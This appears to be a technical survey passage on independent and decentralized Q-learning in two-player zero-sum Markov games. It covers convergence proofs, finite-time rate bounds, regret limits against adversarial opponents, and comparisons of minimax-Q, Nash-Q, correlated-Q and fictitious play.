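The averaged policy is a running average, kept for each state, that moves a fraction α_c toward the current policy on each visit. It gives more weight to recent play than a plain average does. With α_c = c^−0.9, the last quarter of a million visits carries about two-thirds of the weight. Neither agent plays this average. The theorem doesn't show that the policies they do play converge, and it gives no rate of convergence.

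With a positive limiting temperature, the bounds become very loose at high discount factors. The table shows the bounds for λ close to 1, and its first two rows use settings from the paper's simulations.

| Game | γ | T_∞ | D | Bound on the value error | Bound on each player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 3 actions each | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 20 states, 10 actions each | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.92 | 5.2 |
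| Two-state matching pennies | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.23 | 17.7 |

In two-state matching pennies, no player can gain more than 20, so a bound of 17.7 is almost uninformative. The actual error may be much smaller, because tossing a fair coin in both states is consistent with softmax play at every temperature in this game.

The algorithm is also rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. If the opponent's policy converges, the agent's value estimates converge to the value of a best response, and its averaged policy converges to a best response. If the limiting temperature is positive, both results hold approximately. The proof treats the opponent's moves as random events in the environment and adds a dummy player with one action, which makes the problem a special case of the main theorem. It assumes that the opponent's final policy gives every action a positive probability.

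*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites this work as evidence that independent Q-learning methods converge in two-player zero-sum games. The theorem shows this for the modified algorithm but not for plain Q-learning, which has none of the changes in the first table.

### Why the proof works

Shapley's calculation replaces each state's value with the minimax value of its stage game. Sayin and colleagues write the update of the value estimates as a noisy version of this:

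v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + β_c [ val(G_s) + e − v̂(s) ].

G_s is the stage game at state s defined by the agent's current value estimates. The tracking error e is the difference between the agent's average Q-entry and the minimax value of that game. If e eventually stays within d of zero, Shapley's contraction brings the value estimates within d/(1−γ) of the equilibrium values. The rest of the proof shows that e becomes small.

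**Freezing the values.** Between two visits to a state, the value estimates change by a negligible amount compared with the Q-step. For the fast learning in that state, they can therefore count as constants. What remains is softmax learning in a fixed one-state game, and the two agents' Q-values for that state follow the smooth equations

dQ₁/dt = G₁y − Q₁

dQ₂/dt = G₂x − Q₂,

where x and y are the two agents' current softmax policies and G₁ and G₂ are their estimated payoff matrices.

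**Showing that the perceived game becomes zero-sum.** The earlier proofs for one-state games don't apply here because G₁ and G₂ may not sum to zero. An agent's Q-values may also not correspond to any policy the opponent could be playing. Sayin and colleagues handle both problems with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along every path until it reaches zero:

V = max{0, S − λ(m + T ln n)} + ‖Q₁ − G₁ȳ‖² + ‖Q₂ − G₂x̄‖².

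S is the sum of what the two agents expect to earn according to their own tables, including T times the entropy of their policies. The mismatch m is the largest amount by which their estimated payoffs fail to sum to zero, and n is the number of joint actions. The agents don't have to compute the averages x̄ and ȳ of past policies, which only the proof uses.

The squared terms decay as e^(−2t), so each agent's Q-values come to match the opponent's averaged policy. When S exceeds λ(m + T ln n), the excess falls at least as fast as e^(−t). Therefore, the two agents can't both stay optimistic about the same state.

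In the earlier game, state S leads to C or D, and both players value C at 0.8 because each expects to exploit the other there. The payoffs in C sum to zero, so at a temperature of 0.01, learning in C reduces the total the two players expect to earn there to at most about 0.01 × ln 4 = 0.014. Their value estimates for C slowly adjust to match, and the mismatch in S shrinks from 1.52 to about 0.013.

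In other games the mismatch also keeps shrinking because λγ is below 1, but with a positive temperature it may not reach zero.

**Using the contraction.** Once the stage game is nearly zero-sum, its minimax value lies between the payoff that agent 1's averaged policy guarantees and the payoff agent 1 could get from a best response to agent 2's averaged policy. The difference between these payoffs is approximately the sum of the two agents' best-response payoffs, which the previous step showed to be close to zero. Agent 1's average Q-entry must then be close to the minimax value, so the tracking error is small and Shapley's contraction completes the convergence argument.

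Minimax-Q has no tracking error because each agent solves the stage game directly. To do this, an agent needs to see its opponent's actions and know that the game is zero-sum.

### What the simulations tested

Sayin and colleagues simulated a randomly generated game with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6. They ran it 20 times with step sizes of c^−0.9 and 1/c. When the transitions met only the weaker condition, the value estimates came close to the equilibrium values. The estimates converged to those values when the transitions met the stronger condition and the temperature followed the slower schedule. In both cases the spread across runs narrowed over time.

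The game was less varied than its five states suggest, because the random rewards in state s were multiplied by exp(s²) before all the rewards were rescaled. Rewards in state 4 were therefore roughly 1/8,000 of those in state 5, and rewards in the other states were smaller still. In states 1 to 4, nearly all the value came from the chance of moving to state 5 later.

The simulation also did not test what happens as the temperature approaches zero. The slower schedule started at 0.07, and after a million visits to a state the temperature was still 0.066. Halving it would have taken about 3 × 10^98 visits. The simulation does show that the algorithm can do much better than the bounds, since the bound on the value error at a fixed temperature of 0.066 is about 2.2, and no value can exceed 2.5.

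They also tested a game with 20 states, 10 actions per player and γ = 0.5, and showed one run for each reachability condition. The sums of the two players' value estimates approached zero, as the proof predicts. One version had a minimum temperature of 0.02 and the other had none. But the temperature started at 0.1 in both and fell only to about 0.094 after a million visits, still far above the minimum.

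The plots show only value estimates, not the duality gap or the policies. The experiments didn't include plain Q-learning, so they don't show how much each change to the algorithm contributed. The discount factors were also low. At γ = 0.6, rewards more than five steps ahead make up less than 8% of the total weight, compared with 74% at γ = 0.95.

### What should be slow?

Decentralized Q-learning updates its policies faster than its value estimates. The estimates are therefore inaccurate for the current policies, but they change slowly enough that each state's stage game can be treated as a fixed one-state game, where softmax learning is known to converge. The actor-critic learners of Geng and colleagues instead updated their value estimates faster than their policies. This allows the estimates to be accurate for the current policies, but play can become chaotic without exploration, as it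 did with their learners.

In 2018, Pérolat and colleagues proposed another method with fast values and slow policies. Their convergence proof covers only games in which play visits each state at most once, and they left general zero-sum Markov games as an open problem. Ozdaglar and colleagues link slow values to evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people change their choices faster than their preferences.

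Another option is for one player to learn much more slowly than the other. In 2020, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that such a method converges for agents that update their policies by gradient steps. But the players must agree on who will learn slowly, which Sayin and colleagues see as a form of coordination. In their own algorithm, both players follow the same rule with the same step sizes.

Slow value updates are not limited to Q-learning. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a version of fictitious play that uses them, but Martucci and colleagues point out that such methods require observing the opponent's actions or strategy.

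### A fast critic and a slow critic

Donmez and colleagues add a third speed. In their actor-dual-critic method, the local Q-table serves as the fast critic, the stored policy as the actor and the value estimates as the slow critic. Each agent updates its Q-table as in decentralized Q-learning, except without the cap on the step. After each step, the policy in every state moves toward the epsilon-greedy response to the Q-table:

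π(s) ← π(s) + α [ br_ε(Q(s,·)) − π(s) ].

The value estimates move toward the average Q-table entry under the policy, even for states that the agents didn't visit. At step k, the step sizes are k^−p for the Q-table, k^−q for the policies and 1/k for the values, where 0.5 < p < q < 1. The Q-table can therefore keep up with the opponent's policy, and the policies can approach the equilibrium of each stage game before the values change much.

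Suppose an agent in matching pennies plays heads half the time, ε is 0.002, and the agent's entry for heads rises slightly above its entry for tails. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner would immediately start playing heads 99.9% of the time. With a policy step of 0.01, the actor would play heads 50.5% of the time after one update. If the higher entry keeps switching between heads and tails, the actor stays close to an even mix.

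The actor is a weighted average of past responses, much like the averaged policy in the theorem of Sayin and colleagues, but here the agents actually play it. The convergence theorem is therefore about the policies in use. With probability 1, the most either player could gain by switching to a best response ends up at or below

2ε r_max/(1−γ)²,

where r_max is the largest expected reward in absolute value. For payoffs of ±1/2 and γ = 0.95, this is 400ε, or 0.8 at ε = 0.002.

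Epsilon-greedy responses also make it safer to divide by probability. With three actions and ε at 0.002, every action has a probability of at least 0.00067, so the division multiplies a step by at most 1,500. With softmax, this limit grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

The theorem has a stronger reachability condition than either of those above. For every pair of actions in every state, the game must be able to move directly to any state. Two-state matching pennies doesn't meet this condition, because heads always switches the state. Soccer doesn't either, because players can't cross the field in one move. Donmez and colleagues say that a weaker condition would be possible for zero-sum games, but they wanted one framework that also covered games in which all agents receive the same rewards, and the weaker condition would complicate the proof for those games.

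They give a full proof only for those shared-reward games. For zero-sum games they outline the steps and rely on earlier work, including that of Sayin and colleagues, to argue that the stage games become zero-sum. The outline's formula for the average payoff mistakenly leaves out the case in which both players explore at once, a term proportional to ε². Restoring it doesn't break the argument, because the payoffs with exploration are then weighted averages of the original ones, so each round of Shapley's calculation still shrinks errors by a factor of γ.

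## How fast can independent learners approach equilibrium, and when can they not?

The convergence theorem for decentralized Q-learning covers only value estimates and averaged policies, and only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Since 2021, several teams have bounded the duality gap of the agents' current policies after a finite number of steps. None of their algorithms is plain Q-learning, but as in decentralized Q-learning, each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs but not the opponent's actions.

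### What a rate means

A rate of t^(-1/4) means that after t steps the gap is at most t^(-1/4) times a constant that depends on the game, ignoring logarithmic factors in t. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps at this rate and 256 times as many at a rate of t^(-1/8).

Averaged policies converge faster. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-play algorithm, V-learning, that finds a pair of policies with gap ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes only four times as many rounds. But V-learning gets this pair by averaging past policies, as Cai and colleagues point out.

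The policies in use can't converge that fast in general. Zhang cites a 2025 result by Fiegel and colleagues that, in one-state games, learners with this limited information can't guarantee a last-iterate rate better than t^(-1/4), measured in mean square. One reason is that the policies in use don't benefit from averaging, which cancels the fluctuations of individual policies. Learners that see each other's actions can do better.

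### Keeping every state within reach

Most of these results need the uniform hitting-time assumption, which says that a single finite number L bounds the expected number of steps from any state to any other, whatever stationary policies the two players use. This is essentially the stronger of the two reachability conditions for decentralized Q-learning, because players trying to avoid a state for as long as possible gain nothing by using non-stationary policies.

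Two-state matching pennies therefore has no such L, and neither does Littman's soccer game. In the version of matching pennies that picks the next state at random on 1% of moves, the game leaves its current state on at least 0.5% of moves, so L is 200. Moving the soccer players to a random position on 1% of moves would give that game an L of at most 76,000.

### Four bounds on the gap

In 2021, Wei and colleagues gave the first rate for the policies of independent learners in zero-sum Markov games, using a gradient method. In 2023, Cai and colleagues published a slightly slower rate, but for the policies in use at every step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same rate as Wei and colleagues for learners more like Q-learners. In October 2026, Zhang improved Cai and colleagues' rate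 to t^(-1/4) with a method called Adaptive Regularized TD Learning.

| Method | Bound on the gap after t steps | Policies covered | Extra play to halve the bound | Extra play to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | t^(-1/8) | Final policies only | 256 times | 10^8 times |
| Chen and colleagues | t^(-1/8) | Final policies only, averaged over runs | 256 times | 10^8 times |
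| Cai and colleagues | Just under t^(-1/9) | Policies at every step | Just over 512 times | Just over 10^9 times |
| Zhang | t^(-1/4) | Policies at every step | 16 times | 10^4 times |

(The figures leave out logarithms and constants that depend on the game.)

A guarantee for the final policies requires the designer to choose the amount of play in advance and set the step sizes to match. It doesn't bound the gap during learning, and playing longer with the same settings doesn't bring the gap to zero. Cai and colleagues and Zhang show that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the gap stays below a shrinking bound at every step.

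The methods also differ in what they require. Wei and colleagues' learners need a bound on L, and they must hold their policies fixed for several rounds and then update them simultaneously. Zhang's learners and those of Cai and colleagues need neither the bound nor the coordinated updates. In addition to the hitting-time assumption, Chen and colleagues assume that no pair of deterministic policies makes the game visit its states periodically.

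L also affects the bounds. Cai and colleagues' rate is t^(-1/(9+ν)) for any positive ν, and their bound grows as L^(2+1/ν), so a rate closer to t^(-1/9) comes with a much larger constant. With ν = 1, the rate is t^(-1/10) and doubling L makes the bound eight times as large, so getting back to the original bound takes about a billion times as much play. Zhang's bound grows only as the fourth root of L, so doubling L requires twice as much play.

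### Why the earlier methods are slow

The learners in Chen and colleagues' algorithm work in two loops. In the inner loop, the value estimates stay fixed while each agent updates a local Q-table and moves its policy a small fraction β of the way toward a softmax response to that table. The outer loop then replaces each value estimate with the average Q-table entry under the current policy.

In one-state games, the learners provably approach the quantal response equilibrium at a rate of 1/t, if the gap includes the entropy bonus. This equilibrium differs from the Nash equilibrium, and lowering the temperature to get closer to Nash can make some actions extremely rare. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, a softmax player may choose one action only about twice in a billion moves, so it learns almost nothing about that action. The amount of play required by the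 proof then grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, an earlier version of the work, had a bound of order 1/ε² steps, but only for reaching a gap of ε plus the error caused by softmax.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by mixing in a small share of uniformly random play, equal to the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, each of the two actions now has a probability of at least 5%. The rate follows from three requirements in their bound for one-state games:

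1. The temperature T must be of order ε, because it adds an error proportional to T.
2. The Q-table's step size α adds noise proportional to √α/T^(3/2), so α must be of order ε^5.
3. The policy's step size β adds a lag proportional to β/(αT²), so β must be of order ε^8.

A policy that moves a fraction β of the way to its target at each step needs about 1/β steps to reach it, so the learners need about ε^(-8) steps.

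Cai and colleagues' rate has a similar explanation. Their learners also use an entropy bonus that shrinks over time, and the gap is roughly proportional to that bonus. The proof requires the value step to shrink like the ninth power of the bonus. The value steps must have an infinite sum, so they can't shrink faster than 1/t, and the bonus therefore can't shrink faster than t^(-1/9).

### How Zhang's method works

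In Cai and colleagues' method, the value estimates average out the noise in the observed payoffs, and they also define the stage games that the policies are learning. Larger steps would allow faster averaging, but the stage games should change slowly. Zhang therefore keeps two estimates for each state. The stage games use the estimate w, while z is a fast running average of the observed targets. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The method repeats the following steps:

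1. It keeps w and a temperature τ fixed until every state has supplied at least one new observation. Zhang calls this period a cover.
2. On each visit to a state during the cover, the agent updates its policy and its estimate z for that state.
3. At the end of the cover, it moves each w(s) toward z(s) by a fraction β of their difference, treating any difference larger than τ as equal to τ. No value can therefore move by more than βτ.
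4. It lowers τ by a small fraction. If the largest difference between z and w is five times τ, this fraction is only a fifth of its normal size.

Clipping the value changes limits how much the stage games can shift between covers, so the policies have time to adapt. Once the policies play their stage games well, z(s) is close to the minimax value of the stage game at s, which w(s) should equal by Shapley's equation. When w(s) is far from this target, it moves βτ toward it per cover, while the target moves by at most γβτ as the values of other states change. The remaining distance therefore shrinks by at least (1−γ)βτ per cover, which is 5% of the step when γ is 0.95.

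A lower temperature τ also reduces the largest allowed change in the value estimates. If τ fell on a fixed schedule, the estimates could almost stop changing while still far from their targets. Zhang's rule slows the fall in τ until the estimates are close to their targets.

The policy update uses a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This makes learning about rare actions less erratic. Suppose an agent plays an action that had a probability of 0.1 and incurs a loss of 0.5 on the method's scale. To account for how rarely it plays the action, the agent divides the loss by 0.1, which gives 5. With a step size of 0.1 and no other terms, a plain exponential update would cut the action's probability to 0.063, but the log-barrier update cuts it only to 0.095.

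The t^(-1/4) rate comes from how β depends on τ. Once τ is small, β is proportional to τ^4, and each cover lowers τ by a fraction proportional to β. Each halving of τ therefore takes about 16 times as many covers as the one before. The gap is at most proportional to τ, and the average length of a cover is at most proportional to L + 1, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the bound guarantees in practice

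Although t^(-1/4) matches the limit for one-state games, the constant in Zhang's bound can be enormous. It is proportional to

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / (1−γ)^(9/4),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. In the version of two-state matching pennies with 1% random moves, L is 200 and the largest possible gap is 20. With γ at 0.95, the bound falls below 1 only after about 2.6 × 10^16 steps, even if the remaining constants and logarithms are ignored. At γ = 0.5, getting the bound down to the same 5% of the maximum takes 100,000 times less play. The learners may do much better than this worst-case bound, but Zhang's main text includes no simulations to test that.

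The agents also share more information than they do in decentralized Q-learning. Each must know that the payoffs are opposite, how many actions the other has and the full list of states. Both start with the same estimates and see the same states, and each can work out the other's payoff from its own, so their copies of w, z and τ always match. This avoids the mismatched value estimates that make the decentralized Q-learning proof difficult. But Zhang's learner is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, so if the opponent's policy converges, the learner converges to a best response even when the opponent runs a different algorithm.

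### Without the hitting-time assumption

Cai and colleagues also have a result for games in which some states may become unreachable, using a weaker measure called path convergence. At each visited state, they compute the gap of the current policies in that state's stage game, assuming both players will play the equilibrium from the next state on. The average of these gaps goes to zero at a rate of t^(-1/10).

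Path convergence places no requirement on states that the game stops visiting. In Raghavan's example, the path gap is zero once the game is stuck in the state where every payoff is 0, so the learners satisfy path convergence even if they have learned nothing about the other state.

Path convergence, like best-iterate convergence, rules out endless cycles such as the four-round one in matching pennies. Cai and colleagues prove that the path gap exceeds a threshold u at no more than a constant times 1/u^9 steps. If u is t^(-1/10), this allows the gap to exceed the threshold at about t^(9/10) of t steps, a share of t^(-1/10). The constant includes 1/(1−γ)^16, which is about 6.6 × 10^20 when γ is 0.95.

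### When the opponent can do anything

These convergence rates assume that both agents run the prescribed algorithm, but a learner might want to do well against an arbitrary opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of an opponent in rock-paper-scissors that plays rock in the first half of K games and paper in the second. Equilibrium play averages 0 against this opponent, but always playing paper would win half the games and tie the rest. The usual goal is low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. In games with one state, exponential-weight algorithms keep total regret to about √K against any opponent.

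In Markov games, this goal is out of reach in general. Tian and colleagues built small games in which the learner has at most two actions, the opponent has at most four, and each step has at most two states. If a round lasts H steps and the learner can't see the opponent's actions, its total regret after K rounds is at least on the order of the smaller of √(2^H K) and K. When H is 40, regret may grow in proportion to K until K reaches about a trillion.

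The construction resembles a combination lock. At each step, one of two states lies on the winning path, and the opponent randomly changes which one from round to round. Only the right action leads to the next state on the path, and the only reward comes at the end. A fixed code of H bits determines the right action in each state, so the same policy wins every round. But the next state looks like a coin flip whichever action the learner takes, so the learner can't tell whether it is still on the path. It gets information about the code only from the final reward, so it has to guess the entire code at once.

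Liu and colleagues proved that seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the difficulty. In their construction, the opponent's action sets the next state at every second step, and the opponent chooses it based on everything that has happened in the round. This lets the opponent imitate an environment with a hidden state, which can take exponentially many rounds to learn. Even an opponent without memory can do this by picking one of H policies at random at the start of each round and keeping the choice secret, so that the choice acts as the hidden state.

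If the opponent reveals its policy after each round, regret over K rounds against the best policy that depends only on the state and the step can grow as slowly as √K. But the algorithm that achieves this keeps a separate weight for every such deterministic policy, which means about a million weights with just two states, two actions and rounds of 10 steps. Liu and colleagues show that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist even if the learner knows the game and the small set of policies from which the opponent chooses, because such an algorithm could solve logic problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. They therefore conclude that an efficient algorithm in the style of Q-learning is unlikely.

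Competing with policies that remember earlier moves in the round is harder still. Suppose a round has 20 steps, and the learner scores only if it matches the opponent's action on the last one. The opponent draws a random sequence of heads and tails each round, so the learner scores half the time on average, whatever it does. After 1,000 rounds, almost all the opponent's sequences will have had different first 19 moves, so a policy that used those moves to look up the last one would have scored nearly every time. The learner's regret against that policy is therefore close to 500, although nothing it had seen could have helped it predict the opponent's next sequence.

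Regret is also calculated as if the opponent would have played the same way whatever the learner did. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) instead compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned if the opponent had reacted to a different policy, and proves that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes the way it reacts over time. Regret can stay near √T over T rounds if the opponent's memory is limited, its way of reacting is fixed and it responds similarly to similar strategies. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner doesn't meet these conditions, because its table depends on its entire history and a tiny change in one entry can reverse its policy.

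A more modest goal is to earn at least the value of the game. Tian and colleagues' algorithm falls short of this by a total of at most about K^(2/3) over K rounds against any opponent, without seeing the opponent's actions. A learner can therefore protect itself in the long run, even though it can't always exploit a weak opponent. Self-play avoids worst cases such as the combination lock because the designer chooses both players' algorithms.

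### When the game is not zero-sum

If the payoffs are not opposed, learners may not reach even an approximate equilibrium quickly, even when all of them follow the prescribed algorithm. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in September 2026 for the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a pair of policies from a known list, and neither player could gain on average by committing in advance to some other policy. If independent learners have low regret, the list of all the policy pairs they have used is approximately such an equilibrium, so learners that quickly reached low regret would also provide a fast way to compute one.

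The theorem covers two-player discounted games with arbitrary payoffs. For any fixed rational discount factor and any exponent C, there is an exponent K such that no polynomial-time algorithm can take any game of size N and find a list of at most N^C policy pairs that forms a coarse correlated equilibrium to within N^(-K). The two players must randomize independently within each pair, as independent learners do. The limit also applies to a central computer that knows the whole game.

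The proof turns a one-state game with n actions per player and arbitrary payoffs into a Markov game whose length grows with log n. If the list is short compared with the length of the game, a player who watches the opponent's moves can predict them almost as well as if it knew which pair the referee had drawn. Some pair on the list must then be close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because otherwise the player could gain by deviating. Computing approximate Nash equilibria for such one-state games takes roughly n^(log n) time under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria. The hypothesis is that the hardest problems in this class take exponential time.

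The theorem only covers learning to within an error of N^(-K). This target shrinks as the game grows, because discounting over log n steps makes the payoffs at the end of the constructed game very small. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast learning to within a fixed error, such as 0.01. It also concerns the hardest games, not typical ones, and doesn't show that learners can never converge.

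Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm for independent learners that works in all discounted games, but it can be extremely slow. In a game of H steps, its average regret falls like T^(-3/(3H+1)) over T rounds if the agents see their exact Q-values after every round. With 10 steps, halving the regret takes about 1,300 times as many rounds. At γ = 0.95, a truncated game needs 72 steps to leave out at most 0.5 of a possible total discounted reward of 20, and each halving then takes about 6 × 10^21 times as many rounds.

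This limit does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria are much easier to compute. Linear programming solves a one-state zero-sum game in polynomial time, so the proof has no hard problem to start from. All equilibria of a zero-sum stage game also have the same value, so Shapley's calculation can assign each state a single value. In other games, a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the value of the next state depends on which one the players choose.

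With more than two players, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee that equilibria are easy to find. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, studies networks of players who interact in pairs and whose payoffs add up to zero. In discounted games without a fixed end, finding even approximate stationary equilibria for such networks is PPAD-hard in general, a result Ma credits to Park and colleagues. For games with a fixed number of steps, Ma proves that the policies in use reach a gap of ε after about 1/ε updates. But each player in this method knows the full rules of the game and the other players' current policies.

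## How do algorithms designed for games compare?

An independent learner can't tell a change in the game from a change in its opponent. Some algorithms avoid this problem by recording the opponent's actions. Others replace the Q-learning update with a rule that tolerates changing rewards. Ozdaglar and colleagues see many of these algorithms as ways to compute an equilibrium rather than rules that self-interested agents would naturally adopt.

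### Minimax-Q step by step

Littman's minimax-Q keeps a joint table Q(s,a,b), a value estimate V(s) for each state and a mixed policy π. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws its action a from π(s), except on a fixed share of moves, when it chooses at random.
2. It observes the opponent's action b, its own reward r and the next state s'.
3. It updates one entry: Q(s,a,b) ← (1−α) Q(s,a,b) + α [ r + γ V(s') ].
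4. It solves the stage game at s, using the current entries Q(s,a,b) as payoffs. The solution gives a new policy π(s) and a new value V(s).

Step 4 is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The agent looks for probabilities π(a) and the largest number v such that

Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,b) ≥ v for every opponent action b.

This largest v becomes V(s). Rock, paper, scissors has three inequalities, one for each opponent action, and the solution is v = 0 with a probability of 1/3 for each action.

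Raghavan's game, with a discount factor of 0.5, illustrates a full update. Suppose agent 1's entries in state 1 are 3 if both players choose the first action, 1.5 if both choose the second and 0 if they differ. Agent 1 then plays the first action a third of the time, which guarantees it an expected value of 1. If both players choose the first action, agent 1 receives 3 and the game stays in state 1, so the target is 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, the entry rises from 3 to 3.05. Solving the stage game again gives a value of 1.005 and a 33.0% chance of playing the first action, both slightly closer to the correct 1.070 and 30%.

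### Why the opponent's policy drops out

The average target for an entry of the joint table is

r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a,b) val[Q(s')],

where val[Q(s')] is the minimax value of the stage game at s'. The opponent's action b identifies the entry, but the opponent's probabilities appear nowhere. In Raghavan's game, a local learner's target for the first action is 3.5 when the opponent also chooses the first action and 0 when it doesn't, so the average depends on how often the opponent does each. Minimax-Q stores the two cases in separate entries, whose average targets stay the same however the opponent changes its policy.

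The operation that produces these targets is also a contraction, for the same reason as the one in Shapley's equation. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their minimax values also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the difference between the new targets to at most γd. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019) prove the contraction for joint tables in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.

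Once the contraction is fixed, the rest of the single-agent proof applies. In *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Szepesvári and Littman (1999) proved a theorem that covers both ordinary Q-learning and Q-learning for Markov games. It lets one prove that an algorithm updating a few entries at a time converges by checking a simpler version that updates all of them at once. For minimax-Q, the simpler version is essentially Shapley's calculation from 1953. Lee (2023) analyzes minimax-Q's error after a finite number of steps.

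As minimax-Q's table becomes more accurate, the policy it plays improves too. If every entry is within e of its correct value, the policy guarantees at least the value of the game minus 2e/(1−γ). In soccer, where γ is 0.9, entries accurate to 0.005 limit the loss to 0.1. So minimax-Q's guarantee applies to the last iterate, apart from the moves it makes at random.

The proof requires the players to try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, but the agent chooses only one action in each pair. Until the opponent plays a particular action, the entries for that action keep their initial values. If those values are too high, the agent treats the action as harmless, and the opponent can later use it to win.

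Diddigi and colleagues also speed up the contraction in games that often stay in the same state. They mix the usual target with the current state's own minimax value, using a weight that can exceed 1. If every pair of actions has at least a 50% chance of leaving the state unchanged and γ is 0.95, the error shrinks by about 9.5% per round instead of 5%. This doesn't help in two-state matching pennies, because heads always switches the state.

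### What safety costs

In a game as small as Littman's soccer, the main burden of minimax-Q is computation rather than storage. Its joint table has 19,000 entries, five times as many as a local table's 3,800. At each step, a plain Q-learner only has to find the highest of five numbers, but minimax-Q has to solve a linear program with six unknowns: five action probabilities and the state's value v. Over a million training steps, each minimax-Q learner solves a million of these programs.

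Littman acknowledged that having to solve linear programs was a problem and suggested approximate solutions. Iterative methods seemed promising to him because the program for a state changes only slightly between visits. When players take turns, the agent needs no linear program, because it can find the minimax value by comparing entries in its Q-table.

Minimax-Q also plays too cautiously to fully exploit weak opponents. In matching pennies, it plays heads and tails with equal probability even against an opponent that always shows heads. In soccer, the Q-learner trained against random play won about 74% more games against the random player than minimax-Q trained the same way, in the same number of steps. In Bowling and Veloso's terms, minimax-Q is convergent but not rational.

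### When the payoffs are not opposed

The contraction argument depends on the two players having opposite payoffs. Suppose agent 2 alone chooses between left and right. Agent 1 gets 0 if agent 2 chooses left and 10 if it chooses right. Agent 2 gets 0 from left and −0.01 from right, so it chooses left. If agent 2's payoff for right rises by 0.02 to 0.01, it chooses right, and agent 1's equilibrium payoff rises from 0 to 10. In a zero-sum game, such a small change in one payoff can't change a player's equilibrium payoff that much.

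Three extensions of minimax-Q deal with this problem in different ways.

**Nash-Q** replaces the minimax value with a player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the next stage game. Each agent keeps a joint table for every player, so it must also see the others' rewards. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that it converges if every stage game that arises during learning has an outcome that is best for all players, or if every one has an equilibrium at which no player loses when the others deviate. In either case, the agents must always use that kind of solution in their updates. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to a lemma in the original 1998 proof and strengthens the assumptions to repair it. Both of Hu and Wellman's grid games violated the conditions on stage games, yet learning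 consistently converged in one of them. It sometimes failed to converge in the other, which had several possible equilibrium tables.

**Friend-or-foe Q**, which Littman proposed in 2001, requires the designer to say whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, it is the same as minimax-Q. With a friend, it uses the highest entry in the whole stage game, as if both players cooperated to reach it. Both rules are contractions, so the table always converges, but it gives the values of a Nash equilibrium only if the game has one of the matching kind.

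**Correlated-Q**, from Greenwald and Hall in 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a pair of actions and tells each player only its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. Linear programming finds these equilibria quickly, but a game can have many, so the agents need a common rule for choosing one, such as the highest total payoff. The equilibrium values can jump in the same way as Nash values, and there is no general convergence proof.

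In a two-player zero-sum game, all three algorithms have the same update targets as minimax-Q, because every Nash or correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum stage game gives each player its minimax value.

### Fictitious play with slow values

Fictitious play does not use a linear program or assume that the game is zero-sum. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) extends it to Markov games by using two timescales, as decentralized Q-learning does. Each agent keeps a joint table and, for each state, a running average of the opponent's actions, which serves as its belief about the opponent's policy there.

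The agent plays the action with the highest expected value under its belief about the opponent's play. In state A of two-state matching pennies with payoffs of ±1/2, suppose agent 1 has the correct joint table, with 0.5 when it scores and −0.5 when it doesn't, and believes that agent 2 plays heads 60% of the time. Heads has an expected value of 0.1 and tails −0.1, so agent 1 plays heads. If agent 2 shows tails and the step size is 0.05, the belief falls to 57%.

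The table changes much more slowly. Its target is r + γ v̂(s'), where

v̂(s') = max_a Σ_b ŷ(b|s') Q(s',a,b)

and ŷ is the agent's belief about the opponent's policy. Minimax-Q uses the worst case over all opponents here, while fictitious play uses the opponent it has observed. It can therefore exploit a weak opponent, and its beliefs still converge to an equilibrium if both agents use it. As with decentralized Q-learning, the agents' estimates may not sum to zero, and the proof deals with this in much the same way.

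If the agents know the rewards and transition probabilities, their beliefs and tables converge exactly, provided that play keeps returning to every state. If they have to learn from samples, they must also explore on a share ε of moves. Each player's possible gain against the other's average play then ends up at most

2εD (1+γ)² / (γ(1−γ)³),

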